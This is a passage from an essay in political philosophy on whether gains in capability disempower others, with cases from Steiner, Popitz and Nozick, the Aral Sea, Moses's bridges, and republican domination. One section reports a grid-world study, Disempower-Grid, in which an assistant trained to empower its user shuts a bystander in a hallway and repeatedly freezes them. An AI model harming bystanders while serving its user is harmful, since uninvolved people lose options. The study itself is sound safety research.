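4. Therefore any freedom that one person gains, others lose.

The idea that people are free as long as nothing physically prevents them from acting goes back to Hobbes. Garnett (2022) counts Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer among its modern defenders. One person's freedom is connected to another's because people need things and places in order to act. A blog post, *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006), restates the point that anyone who lacks control of what an act requires lacks it because other people have it.

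On this view, inventions do not increase total freedom. Steiner argued that being able to fetch a beer from the refrigerator does not make people freer than the residents of classical Athens, who had no refrigerators. His reason was that refrigerators also bring many new acts that other people prevent, such as taking a beer from a neighbour's refrigerator.

Suppose two neighbours own one can each, so each is free to drink one of the two cans. If they brew until they have ten each, each is free to drink ten cans out of twenty, which is still half. Steiner measured a person's freedom only as a fraction of the total, as Berblinger explains in *Das Recht auf gleiche ursprüngliche Freiheit* (2000). Such fractions always add up to 1, like the voters' scores on the Shapley-Shubik index. But Steiner used fractions because he took the total to be constant, so the fractions cannot also be evidence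 that the total is constant.

By this measure, Clara's desalination plant makes Ned less free, because he now controls 5 units out of 16 instead of 5 out of 10. Yet he can water every field he could water before, so he has lost only relative power.

Critics disagree about where the argument fails. Berblinger rejects the premise that control can only pass from one person to another, because people also make new things. He imagines pearl divers who cannot work the richest bed in a group of islands because a man breeds crocodiles there to sell as palace guards. They could pay him to hold the animals back, but he would charge more than the extra pearls are worth. Then somebody invents an iron diving cage. The divers can now harvest the pearls without stopping the breeder, so the islanders have more things to use.

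The breeder loses the power to keep the divers out, though Berblinger thinks this loss is smaller than the divers' gain. His example therefore counts against a fixed total of power, but the divers' gain still takes power from someone else. When Clara builds her plant, by contrast, Ned does not lose control of anything he had.

Control can also disappear without passing to anyone. In another of Berblinger's examples, two countries fight a war of annihilation and destroy each other's goods, leaving both populations able to do less than before.

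Steiner writes that all made things ultimately come from natural resources, which suggests an answer to the point about new things. The steel in Clara's plant was once ore and its water was once in the sea, so she controls matter that others might have used. This may be a real loss to someone who wanted the ore. But losing the use of six particular units of seawater hardly matters to Ned, because the ocean has so much more.

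*Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 1996) argues that two people can have the same freedom at once. Steiner argued that the tennis players Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990, but could not both be free to win. The reviewer replies that both were free to concede a match between them. They could not both have conceded, but nobody would have stopped either one from doing so.

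Ian Carter's *A measure of freedom* (1999) treats freedom as measurable. According to Berblinger, Carter's measure depends on how likely other people are to prevent an act, not on whether they conceivably could. This, too, undermines the premise that only one person at a time can have a given freedom. If two households share a rowing boat and each wants it on one day in ten, chosen at random, each has a nine in ten chance of finding it available. By this measure, both have most of the freedom that a sole owner would have. Berblinger objects that freedom depends on what others could do if they wanted to, since their wishes may change.

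Carter nevertheless follows Steiner in measuring freedom as a fraction, because he wants to know how much people allow one another to do of what technology makes possible. Berblinger finds this useful but also wants an absolute measure, since a fraction does not show gains that everybody shares.

Steiner applied his law to the abolition of slavery and thought that the slaves gained the freedom their owners lost. The libertarian writer Matt Zwolinski, in *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, also uses abolition to show that adding up a society's freedom is harder than it looks, because the owners lost some freedoms. J. C. Lester replies, in *Responding to Zwolinski on Freedom*, that the owners lost only licence, the ability to impose on others, which is not liberty. This in effect rejects Steiner's definition of freedom, but it does not settle the question about power, because the owners lost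 the ability to make people work for them, whether or not we call that ability a freedom.

Even if the law were successfully defended, it would not show that *power-to* has a fixed total. By Steiner's definition, only other people can make someone unfree, so a man who accidentally locks himself in a cell is not unfree to go to the theatre, as the Bleeding Heart Libertarians reviewer points out. If he learns to pick the lock, he gains the power to go, and nobody loses any freedom.

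### Rank and security

People cannot make more first places the way they can make more fresh water. The economist Fred Hirsch called goods *positional* when their value to one person depends on how much others have, or when crowding spoils them. He argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that economic growth cannot provide more of them for everyone.

Suppose a hundred people apply for ten well-paid jobs, and employers choose the ten with the most schooling. If one applicant gets in by studying for an extra year, they take a job that someone else would have had. If all hundred study for an extra year, the same ten people get the jobs as if nobody had, and everyone has spent a year on it. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

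The course may also teach something useful. A nurse who learns to set bones can help more patients, no matter how many other nurses can do it too. The same training can therefore add to what people can do in one respect and only change their ranking in another. Money can likewise pay for a new well or for the winning bid on an existing one.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how states can make one another less secure without wanting to. Much of what a state does to protect itself, such as raising an army, also makes it better able to attack. A neighbour cannot be sure of that state's intentions, so it arms too, and both may end up poorer and no safer. Each build-up reduces the other state's relative power, even though neither has taken anything from the other in the way Clara took Ned's water.

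Jervis thought the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Suppose two states have 10,000 soldiers each, and an attacker needs three soldiers for every defender. One state can double its army and still be unable to invade. But if an attacker needs only a fifth more soldiers than the defender, an increase from 10,000 to 13,000 is a threat. Fortresses can make a state safer with less risk to its neighbours, because it cannot move them across the border.

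### From possession to control

Taking a scarce thing can also give the taker power over the people who go without. Popitz illustrated this with a ship in the eastern Mediterranean. Most passengers camped on deck, where there was about one deck chair for every three of them. At first, a chair was free as soon as its occupant stood up, and nobody respected attempts to reserve one. The passengers did not all want to sit at once, so most could find a chair when they wanted one.

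After a stop in port, new passengers took the chairs and claimed them permanently, even when they were not using them. Leaving something on an empty chair still did not protect it, so the owners worked together to drive other people off with gestures and shouts, without coming to blows. They also pushed their chairs closer together and folded up the empty ones to form a kind of barrier.

The owners gained rather little at first. As Popitz points out, they could sit when they needed to, as all the passengers could before, but now the others could not. Suppose there were 90 passengers and 30 chairs, and under the old rule each passenger had a nine in ten chance of finding a chair when he wanted one. In the spirit of Carter's measure, we can add up these chances to get a total of 81. Under the new rule, 30 owners are certain of a chair and 60 passengers have no chance of one, so the total is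 30. The owners' share of the total has risen by 3, and the other passengers' share has fallen by 54.

Popitz predicted that if the voyage went on, the owners would start to lend chairs to some of the others in return for services, mainly guarding the chairs. The passengers would then be divided into owners, guards, and people with nothing, whom the owners and guards could blame for not taking the work. Possessing a few chairs would have given the owners power over other people by Dahl's definition.

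The majority could have stopped this, but Popitz explains why doing so is hard. An owner who wants to leave his chair needs a neighbour to watch it, and the neighbour has reason to help because he will soon want the same favour. The owners also reassure one another that their claims are just, and their confidence impresses the rest. The people without chairs agree only that the owners should lose theirs. There are not enough chairs for everyone, so each person has to risk a fight without knowing whether he will get a chair, and those who capture one may decide that the fight is over. Restoring the old rule is harder still, because people who believe in it give up their chairs whenever they stand up, while people who reject it keep theirs.

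Someone who makes something new can gain control over others in a similar way. Another of Popitz's examples is an improvised prisoner-of-war camp, where food arrived raw, fuel was scarce and the rules forbade open fires. Four prisoners pooled everything they had and, after long work, built a stove that needed little fuel. At first the others paid to use it. Then they had to perform services for the four, and eventually the four let them use it as a favour.

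Nobody built a second stove. At first, no other group worked together closely enough to build one, and by the time one might have, the four had enough helpers and ways to retaliate to prevent it. Building the first stove had given the other prisoners a way to cook. The four reduced what the other prisoners could do only when they stopped them from building their own stove.

### Enough and as good

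In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that people can rightly take things nobody owns by working on them, at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". In his example, a man who takes a long drink from a river injures nobody, because he leaves a whole river of the same water. Clara's use of seawater easily passes this test, but her strong pump fails it because it leaves Ned with 2 units instead of the 5 he used to have.

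The American philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a strict reading of this proviso seems to forbid almost all taking. Suppose a valley has ten fields, ten settlers each claim one, and an eleventh arrives to find none left. The tenth settler broke the proviso by taking the last field. But then the ninth left the tenth no field he could rightly take, so the ninth broke it too, and so on back to the first.

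Nozick therefore proposed a weaker test. People may take a thing if this leaves nobody worse off than if it had stayed open for everyone to use, and they can meet this test by compensating those who would otherwise lose. The eleventh settler cannot have a field, but he may live better as a blacksmith in a farmed valley than he would have by foraging in a wild one.

By contrast, nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever they like. Nozick thought this limit would apply even if there had been several waterholes and all but one dried up through no fault of its owner. But he thought a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common ingredients may refuse to sell it. She leaves nobody worse off, because without her there would be no drug.

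The owners of the deck chairs fail Nozick's test. The other passengers used to use the chairs freely, so they are worse off even if they can now earn a turn by standing guard. The prisoners who built the stove pass the test, but their threats against anyone who built another made people worse off.

Berblinger explains that Steiner preferred a test based on shares, because he thought everyone has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources. If the aquifer belongs to Clara and Ned alone, she may draw 8 of its 10 units only if she pays him for 3 of them. This may protect Ned better than a comparison with unowned water, since he gets an equal share even if he would have pumped only 1 unit himself.

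The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Nozick's test is too easy to pass. Suppose Clara claims the whole aquifer, lines the ditches to reduce seepage, and hires Ned to work her fields for slightly more than he earned from his own. Ned is no worse off by Nozick's test. But he might have lined the ditches himself if Clara had not claimed the water first, and he now takes orders from the only person who has water.

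## Gaining capability by changing the conditions others live under

Clara can also make Ned less capable without affecting his well. Suppose a river between their farms floods both of them every few years. She builds an embankment along her side, and she can now plant wheat where she used to have only rough grazing. The embankment also sends more of the floodwater onto Ned's side. He has as much land and well water as before, but he can no longer count on a crop from his lowest fields. Clara gave him no orders and took nothing from him, and she may not have thought about him at all.

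Popitz remarked that people who alter realities generally alter the conditions of existence for others as well as themselves. Bales quotes the passage to show that people can disempower others by *using* power-to, not only by the way they acquire it. Popitz's examples include people who cultivate land and plant trees as well as people who poison forests and kill life in rivers and lakes. Each, he wrote, "decides possibilities and burdens for generations to follow". The possibilities matter as much as the burdens here. If Clara plants a row of poplars that happens to shelter Ned's orchard from the wind, she has altered his conditions of existence, and he can grow more fruit.

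### From the maker to the later user

Popitz called this the power of data constitution. Clara moves some earth for reasons of her own, and the earth stays where she put it. When the river next rises, it reaches higher on Ned's fields than it otherwise would have. Ned, or whoever has bought the farm from him by then, has to take this into account when deciding what to plant, and Clara need not know who that person is.

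As long as the aquifer refills each day, Ned loses water to Clara's pump only while she runs it, and he can draw his 5 units again the morning after she switches it off. The embankment keeps sending water toward him even after she gives up farming. He can't stop it by giving in, as he could with a threat. He has to either persuade somebody to dig the bank up or build his own. A second bank makes the river run higher between the two and moves the flood to whoever farms downstream.

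While Clara can afford to lower the bank, whether Ned's fields flood depends partly on what she wants, so by Abizadeh's test she may have power over him. Once nobody can afford to move the bank, nobody has that power over Ned any more, but his loss of power-to can continue.

Some makers count on this. Harrington explains data constitution as the power of "facts on the ground", and the examples include the conquest and settlement of land. If one side builds villages on disputed land, diplomats negotiating the border ten years later have to start from the fact that families live there. But the chain works the same way when the maker has no such plan.

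### The Aral Sea

In 1960 the Aral Sea, between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was the fourth-largest lake in the world, covering about 68,000 square kilometres. It lies in a desert and has no outlet. About a metre of water evaporated from its surface every year, and two rivers, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, replaced most of it. The Soviet Union then diverted much more of their water into canals, largely to grow cotton. Between 1960 and 1990 the irrigated land in the basin grew from about 4.5 million hectares to about 7.6 million, an increase roughly the size of Belgium.

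The rivers had carried about 56 cubic kilometres of water a year into the sea, but in some years of the 1980s almost none arrived. As the sea shrank, its salt stayed behind, and the concentration rose from about 10 grams per litre to about 30, not far below that of the ocean. Most of the native fish could not survive this. The commercial catch fell from about 43,000 tonnes in 1960 to nothing by the early 1980s. The geographer Philip Micklin cited a figure of 60,000 jobs that had depended on the fishery, directly or indirectly, in the 1950s, and these jobs disappeared. The cannery at Moynaq, once a busy port, ran for a while on frozen fish from distant oceans. The town is now many kilometres from the water.

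The fishermen lost their catch even though nobody ordered them to stop fishing and nobody else caught their fish. The irrigators did take river water, which makes the case somewhat like Clara's pump, but the fishing towns had never needed to draw that water themselves. They needed it to reach the sea and keep it fresh enough for bream and carp. With less river water flowing in, evaporation made the sea too salty for these fish, and no fisherman could have traced his loss to a particular canal.

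Many Soviet planners expected the Aral Sea to shrink and thought the water would be worth more on the fields. They may have been right about its value in money, since it irrigated 3 million hectares of farmland. But that did little for fishermen in Moynaq, who got no share of the cotton. The people who worked the new fields didn't get all of the gain in capability either, because the state set cotton quotas and decided what much of the land would grow.

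The Aral Sea kept shrinking after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and by 2007 it covered only about a tenth of its former area. The new states of Central Asia could have closed canals, but the basin's population had more than doubled since 1960, and millions of people now lived off the irrigated land. The canals lasted partly because these people had come to depend on them. Restoring the sea for the fishermen would by then have meant taking water from the farmers.

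Part of the damage has been reversed. In 2005 Kazakhstan completed a dam that keeps the Syr Darya's water in the northern part of the Aral Sea. The water there rose and became fresher, and fishermen again catch several thousand tonnes of fish a year. The dam also holds back water that would otherwise flow into the southern part of the sea, which has mostly dried up.

### The low bridges of Long Island

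The planners of the canals foresaw the effect but did not want it for its own sake. The best-known example of an effect that somebody supposedly did want involves Robert Moses, who built roads, parks and bridges in and around New York City from the 1920s to the 1970s. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that some two hundred overpasses on Long Island, east of the city, were low because Moses wanted to keep buses off his parkways. According to Winner, this was a way to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who often had no car, away from places such as Jones Beach. If he was right, Moses acted on a prejudice by building overpasses that went on excluding people without anyone having to turn them back.

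*Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traces the evidence for this story to two interviews that Robert Caro used in *The Power Broker*, his 1974 biography of Moses, which was Winner's source. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. According to Caro, Moses had told Shapiro to build the bridges low. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, who recalled noticing a low bridge while driving along a parkway. He measured the next one at eleven feet at the kerb and concluded that Moses had meant to keep buses out. His measurement is good evidence of the bridge's height, but not of the reason for it. Joerges could find no earlier source for Moses's intention, and both men were speaking decades after the event.

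Joerges also doubts that the bridges had the effect. People without cars could reach the shore by the railway, which had served Long Island since 1877, or by ordinary roads that ran beside and across the parkways. Parkways across the United States barred buses and lorries anyway. The only exception Joerges found was the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, where bus companies won the right to use it after a long dispute. American engineers told him that the ban and the other routes left no good reason to pay for higher bridges.

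If so, raising all two hundred bridges to fourteen feet would not have let any buses onto the parkways. Their height would have mattered only if New York had lifted the ban. But a legislature can repeal a rule in an afternoon, and rebuilding two hundred bridges takes years. Someone who wanted to keep buses out for good might have had a reason to build low as insurance, even with the ban in place.

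Yet few black families went to Jones Beach, and Joerges thinks they had many reasons to go elsewhere. Moses reported to the mayor in 1951 that the one-way fare of 80 cents was deterring low-income families, who went to overcrowded Coney Island instead. According to Caro, Moses had also vetoed a branch line that would have taken trains to Jones Beach. Caro sees the veto as a sign of class bias and racism, but Joerges notes that not everyone agrees. Whatever the motive, the veto probably did more than the bridges to keep people without cars away, because there was no general ban that would have kept trains out without it.

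Joerges calls Moses undemocratic and thinks he shared the structural racism of his class, although he says Moses never pursued an explicitly racist scheme. In *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), a reply to two critics, Joerges explained that he was interested in how the story of the bridges had spread and changed as authors retold it, and had not set out to disprove Winner's account. In one German version, the parkways had become the only way to reach the beaches. His evidence still makes the bridges a poor example of a builder successfully building his politics into a structure.

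Even when an object hinders people, which people it hinders depends on what else they have. Joerges discusses the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who observed that doors with automatic closers are awkward for anyone carrying packages. These are usually delivery workers, but a millionaire with his arms full has the same trouble. A low bridge likewise blocks a bus whether its passengers are rich or poor. It could sort New Yorkers by income or race only because car ownership varied with income and race, and Moses did not build that difference into the bridges.

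### An assistant, a user and a bystander

It is hard to establish what Moses intended or what would have happened if the bridges had been higher. In a simulation, researchers can set the aims and rerun the same situation with different ones. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) did this in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, using a set of small grid worlds called Disempower-Grid.

They were testing a proposal to train AI assistants to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions determine future states. An assistant trained this way doesn't have to guess what the person wants, which it could get wrong. Earlier studies had tested this with one assistant and one person. But a robot that helps a nurse also moves among patients and other staff, and those studies had not measured the effects on such bystanders.

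Each grid contains an assistant and two simulated people: a *user*, whom the assistant is supposed to help, and a *bystander*. The people move one square at a time and cannot move boxes or walk through boxes, walls or each other. Each receives a reward for reaching their own goal, whatever the other does. In the four example grids, both are heading for the same square, but they can stand on it together, so neither needs the other to fail.

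The two people first learned to reach their goals while the assistant acted at random. Yang and colleagues then froze the people's behaviour and trained the assistant, which could not see anyone's goal and received a reward only for increasing the user's empowerment. They estimated empowerment by simulating a user who moved at random and measuring how much those moves determined where the user ended up. They also tried three simpler objectives in place of empowerment. One was the number of different states the user could reach, and the other two measured how varied those states were.

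The four environments differ in what the assistant can do.

| Environment | What the assistant can do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Push/Pull Adjacent | Walk around, and push or pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box across a hallway and shut the bystander in |
| Push Adjacent | Walk around and push boxes, but not pull them | The user gained less, and the bystander lost about as much |
| Move Any | Move any box, without having a body in the grid | The bystander again lost empowerment |
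| Move Any and Freeze | Move any box, and hold the bystander still for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander more and more often |

In all of these grids, the assistant increased the user's empowerment and reduced the bystander's under all four objectives. The bystander's reward also fell.

The Push/Pull grid is especially relevant to whether one party's gain requires another's loss. The user started in a corner, and the bystander at first had more empowerment and earned more reward. The assistant freed the user by pushing a box to the right, where it blocked the bystander's way out of the hallway. Yang and colleagues point out that the assistant would have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without moving the box. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards. It did neither, because its reward did not depend on what happened to the bystander.

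The freezing is closer to Popitz's power of action than to data constitution, because the assistant acts directly on the bystander and the effect wears off after four steps. Nobody rewarded the assistant for freezing the bystander. It probably did so because the user cannot walk through the bystander. When the bystander wanders around the grid, the user's future position depends less on the user's own moves, so the user's empowerment rises when the bystander stands still.

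To see whether the people's goals mattered, Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of the Push/Pull grid, in which each person has to touch a key before reaching the goal. They moved the keys and goals but kept the walls, boxes and starting positions. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the user's empowerment rose during training while the bystander's fell. This happened in 106 of the 110 versions, including versions in which the two people had different goals. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant could not push the box into place.

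All 110 versions have the same hallway and boxes, and the assistant could not see the goals, so moving them gave it little reason to behave differently. The 96 per cent figure is therefore not the chance that an assistant will disempower a bystander. The variations are better evidence about the cause, because they show that the bystander's loss did not depend on the two people wanting incompatible things.

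### Helping both

A possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well. Yang and colleagues trained it to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment, which they call joint empowerment, and compared the results in the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in about half of these layouts (52 per cent according to the main text, but 51 layouts, or 48 per cent, according to the appendix) and did not change significantly in the rest.

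This worked better than Yang and colleagues had expected, but mostly by preventing a loss. In layouts where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended about 2 per cent higher than with an assistant that acted at random. In the other layouts it ended about 0.6 per cent lower, which could be due to chance.

The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned less than with an assistant that served only the user. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), an earlier conference abstract by the same researchers, described methods that let an assistant empower one person without harming another. Whether the two accounts conflict depends on what we compare the user's position with. In the original Push/Pull layout, the user did worse with the joint assistant than with one that served only the user, but both people did better than with a random assistant.

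It is still unclear why the user had to give up anything if stepping aside would have helped as much as pushing the box. The assistant may have failed to learn the best plan, or the bystander, once free to leave the hallway, may have got in the user's way. Their rewards were independent in that neither person's success reduced what the other could earn, but the two could still slow each other down in a hallway where they could not pass.

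Adding the two scores also lets a large gain for one person outweigh another's loss. Heitzig and Potham used reciprocals to discourage this. With many bystanders, the assistant would have to know what each of them could do, which Yang and colleagues doubt is realistic.

Restricting the assistant did not solve the problem either. When it could push boxes but not pull them, it was less useful to the user and still harmed the bystander about as much. It also could no longer undo its own mistakes.

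### Bottlenecks

Yang and colleagues designed the walls and boxes by hand, because an assistant does not disempower bystanders in every layout. Disempowerment requires a bottleneck, which in these grids is a hallway that only one person or robot can pass through at a time. They also started the user in a corner to sharpen the contrast, though they say this was not strictly necessary. In another example, the assistant opens a path that lets both people reach more of the grid.

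Changing the conditions people live under may harm them less when they have alternatives. If the hallway had had a second exit, the bystander might only have had to walk a few extra steps to avoid the misplaced box. Joerges made much the same point about Long Island, where the parkways were one of several ways to reach the beach. The fishermen of Moynaq, by contrast, had no other sea to fish in.

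The experiments don't show how common bottlenecks are outside the grid, because the researchers put the hallway there. Some bottlenecks are natural, such as a mountain pass or the only river in a desert. Others develop slowly as people adapt to something new. Suppose a town relies on a ferry until someone builds a free bridge beside it. Everyone crosses more easily, and within a few years the ferry company closes. If the bridge's owner then shuts it, people who could cross before it was built are stranded. Building the bridge increased what they could do, but it also led to the loss of their only other way across.

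The simulated people could not adapt. They had learned their habits before the assistant began to act with any purpose, and they kept to them while it rearranged the boxes. A bystander in a hospital corridor could complain to the nurse, move the obstacle or find another door, and so may lose less than the simulated bystander did. The people of Moynaq also had more ways to respond than the simulated bystander, and many moved away, but they had no way to refill the sea.

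## Does a capacity that is never used reduce others' power?

Ned lost something because Clara used her pump and embankment. By contrast, the second farmhand's employer could stop her doing almost anything, but he is easy-going and never has. Republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, hold that she is still unfree because he could stop her. If they are right, a person's capabilities can make others less free even if that person never uses them against anyone.

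The argument runs:

1. A broad enough capacity to act includes the capacity to interfere in other people's choices.
2. Nothing but the holder's own will prevents this interference.
3. People are under someone's domination if only that person's will protects them from interference.
4. Domination disempowers people.
5. Therefore anyone with a broad enough capacity to act disempowers others, however kind they are.

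A broad capacity to act plausibly includes the capacity to interfere. Money that could pay for a well could also pay for thugs, and a doctor who knows which doses cure also knows which ones kill. But a carpenter who learns to slate a roof is hardly a threat to anyone, so the argument cannot show that *every* gain in power-to disempowers somebody. In Bales's terms, domination disempowers people by definition. Most of the dispute is about whether unused power amounts to domination, and whether anything besides the holder's will can restrain it.

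### The kindly master

The Romans called a slave's master *dominus*. Philip Pettit, who has done more than anyone else to revive the Roman idea of freedom, writes in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that they considered a person free if he could make choices without depending on another's will. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, define a person as free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it. Interference includes removing or penalizing an option, threatening to do so, or lying about it. Their list does not include adding an attractive option, as John did when he offered to buy bricks.

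Lovett and Pettit argue that a slave is dominated even if his kindly master lets him do whatever he likes. He seems free if freedom is just the absence of interference, but he acts only with his master's permission, which lasts only as long as the master remains well disposed. They think the same was true of wives in nineteenth-century Britain and America, whose husbands had wide powers over them. A kind man's wife was better off than a cruel man's, but both lived under domination.

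The master's moral principles do not make the slave free either. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, quotes Pettit's reason that someone who thinks interference is wrong may still interfere out of weakness or malice. The slave's freedom therefore requires an outside check on the master. Simpson illustrates this with a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and gets her to promise not to return it until a day after he asks. She interferes by making him wait, but she does not dominate him because she does so on his terms. She would dominate him if she made him wait for his own good without his having arranged it.

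Pettit does not demand complete protection. People have enough if they can look others in the eye without any reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere, a standard he calls the eyeball test. He is mainly concerned with the basic liberties, important choices that the law can protect for everyone at once, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. He also thinks people can dominate others only if they know they have the power to interfere. If an old clause in the farmhand's contract lets her employer forbid her to marry, he does not dominate her in this respect until he learns of it. But he can dominate her without her knowing it.

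A master may be weaker and less clever than his slave, because much of his power comes from laws and customs. Lovett and Pettit point out that northerners helped to maintain slavery in the American South by enforcing the Fugitive Slave Act, which required them to return people who escaped. Gädeke (2019) argues that because domination has this structural side, we should distinguish it from opportunistic power, such as a mugger's power over someone he finds alone in a park. Pettit thinks the mugger dominates his victim too. If Gädeke is right, capability alone is not enough for someone to dominate others, though it may still put them in danger.

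### Does the probability matter?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think we can explain what is wrong with the master's power without redefining freedom. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008), Carter stresses that they were criticising the republican idea of freedom, not republican policies. In their view, how free people are today depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with them later. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* explains that this probability counts whether or not the interference happens. People under someone's unchecked power usually face a higher risk of interference, so a slave is less free than a citizen even in a year when his master leaves him alone.

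Suppose there is a one in fifty chance each week that a moody employer will stop the farmhand from going to town. The chance that she can go every week for a year is then about 35 per cent. With a mild employer, whose weekly chance of stopping her is one in a thousand, the chance that she can go every week rises to about 95 per cent. For Carter and Kramer, the moody employer reduces her freedom a good deal and the mild one very little, whereas Pettit would say that both dominate her.

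According to Goldwater, Carter and Kramer accept that the slave's lack of freedom then depends on probability. Pettit objects that if freedom depended on probability, the farmhand could make herself freer by flattering her employer until he would never want to stop her. In his view, nobody can become free by winning the favor of the powerful.

Kramer answers that if the farmhand can go to town only as long as she flatters her employer, she is not free to go to town *and* tell him what she thinks of him. Carter and Shnayderman also say that liberals care about interference that people would meet if they acted differently. They cite the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who compared a person's liberties to railway lines. If someone blocks a branch line, passengers can go to fewer places, even if they would have stayed on the main line.

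This answer does not cover an employer who would put up with any insult. Kramer accepts that such a person may not reduce anyone's freedom. He imagines a gentle giant with overwhelming strength who keeps to himself and wants only to forage and meditate. According to Simpson, Kramer thinks the giant dominates people without making them less free.

Lovett and Pettit say they do take probability into account. They care how likely a protection is to work *if* someone turns hostile, but they do not think a low risk of hostility can replace protection. Pettit adds that people under someone's power can complain both about any interference they suffer and about being under that power at all. If being under someone's power is not itself a real loss, then unused capability harms others only as much as they have reason to fear its use. That harm may be almost nothing with the gentle giant, but great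 with a warlord who just happens not to have attacked anyone this year.

### Is everyone under domination?

Thomas Simpson argues that on the republican view nobody could ever be free. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere alone, though any two together are. If one is eager to interfere and the other two refuse to help, the slave is at their mercy, because either of them could change their mind and join in. Simpson thinks the slave is dominated even if all three masters are kind. Two of them would then have to change their minds, but only their goodwill stops them from interfering.

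Simpson gives the example of a Dalit, a member of a group at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a village well. If the other villagers have sincerely rejected caste, they will not attack him. But the kindly master's sincerity did not make his slave free, so it is hard to see why the villagers' sincerity should make the Dalit free.

By this reasoning, any group strong enough to overpower someone dominates that person, so even kings and generals are dominated. Republicans could reply that unorganised people have no joint powers, but their own theory requires citizens to have one. The state can protect people from one another, but only citizens acting together can stop the state from dominating them. Simpson compares these citizens to holidaymakers who could rescue a swimmer by forming a chain, though none could alone. He argues that if citizens have the power to resist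 a government, they also have the power to attack any individual among them. He concludes that everyone's freedom depends partly on other people's virtue.

If Simpson is right that republicanism implies everyone is already dominated, a neighbour who becomes very capable cannot make anyone dominated for the first time. The neighbour could still make people's domination worse, since domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, suggests measuring power over others by how much it can affect each person, how much of their lives it covers, and how many people are subject to it. A gain in capability can increase any of these.

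Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might combine may not yet be able to. They imagine a woman who runs in a park every evening, where any two people living nearby could successfully attack her if they acted together. Even if two of them want to, they cannot act together until each knows that the other is willing and they know of a time and place to do it. They are unlikely to find this out, because in a healthy society it is risky to ask a neighbour to help with an assault.

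By contrast, when a black customer entered a café full of white racists in the early twentieth-century American South, they might have dominated him even if they let him drink his coffee. If each of them knew that the others would back anyone who ordered him out, they were already able to act together.

Lovett and Pettit think the citizens of a healthy democracy have this kind of ability to resist an abusive government, because civic groups and memories of past protests have prepared them for it. The same citizens would probably oppose anyone who tried to turn them against a random neighbour.

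This is a good reason to think that a crowd of strangers does not dominate anyone. It is less convincing for three kindly masters who dine together every night and could agree on a plan in a minute. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave may have reason to fear such masters, but they attribute this to the probability that the masters will *become* able to interfere together. On this point they are close to Carter and Kramer. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom might be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague to say for certain.

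Even if Lovett and Pettit are right about groups, their reply does not weaken the argument about a single person or organisation with great capability, because either could act alone.

### What is bad about being under someone's power?

Niko Kolodny doubts that people mainly object to being under someone's power. According to Pettit, he thinks republicans are complaining about a merely possible world where the kindly master turns cruel. Pettit replies that we should distinguish what might come to be from what someone can do now. A gang might form one day and rob the farmhand, but nobody has that power over her yet. Her employer already has the power to dismiss her, even if he never uses it.

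Kolodny thinks the real complaint is about *subordination*, which means ranking below another person, as slaves and members of despised castes do. Unequal power amounts to subordination only if the stronger person uses the power or welcomes having it, or the weaker one submits to it, for instance by showing fear or gratitude. Icardi notes in *Relations of Inferiority* that Kolodny does not consider all inferiority objectionable and thinks it matters less if it is brief, covers only a small part of life or is easy to escape.

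If Kolodny is right, the farmhand may have nothing to complain about as long as her employer takes no pleasure in his power and she does not defer to him. Pettit objects that this gives too small a role to the law. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If the problem were subordination, Torvald could solve it by having only goodwill towards her and not wanting this power, and Nora could help by refusing to defer to him. But she still cannot borrow money without a man's consent, however proudly she behaves.

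Kolodny also believes that only individual human beings can rank above others in this way, so a company's managers can subordinate its workers but the company itself cannot. He would presumably say that an AI system cannot subordinate people either.

### Sparrow on friendly superintelligence

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies the republican argument to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. As Luck (2024) explains in *Freedom, AI and God*, Sparrow thinks this would be bad even if the AI were friendly, because it could still interfere with people whenever it chose.

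Sparrow thinks a system that asks people what they want before it acts would still dominate them, because they could not overthrow it the way citizens can overthrow a government. If the system could never want to act against people's interests, they might keep their freedom. But Sparrow doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence with this limit, or that a system with it would count as an agent.

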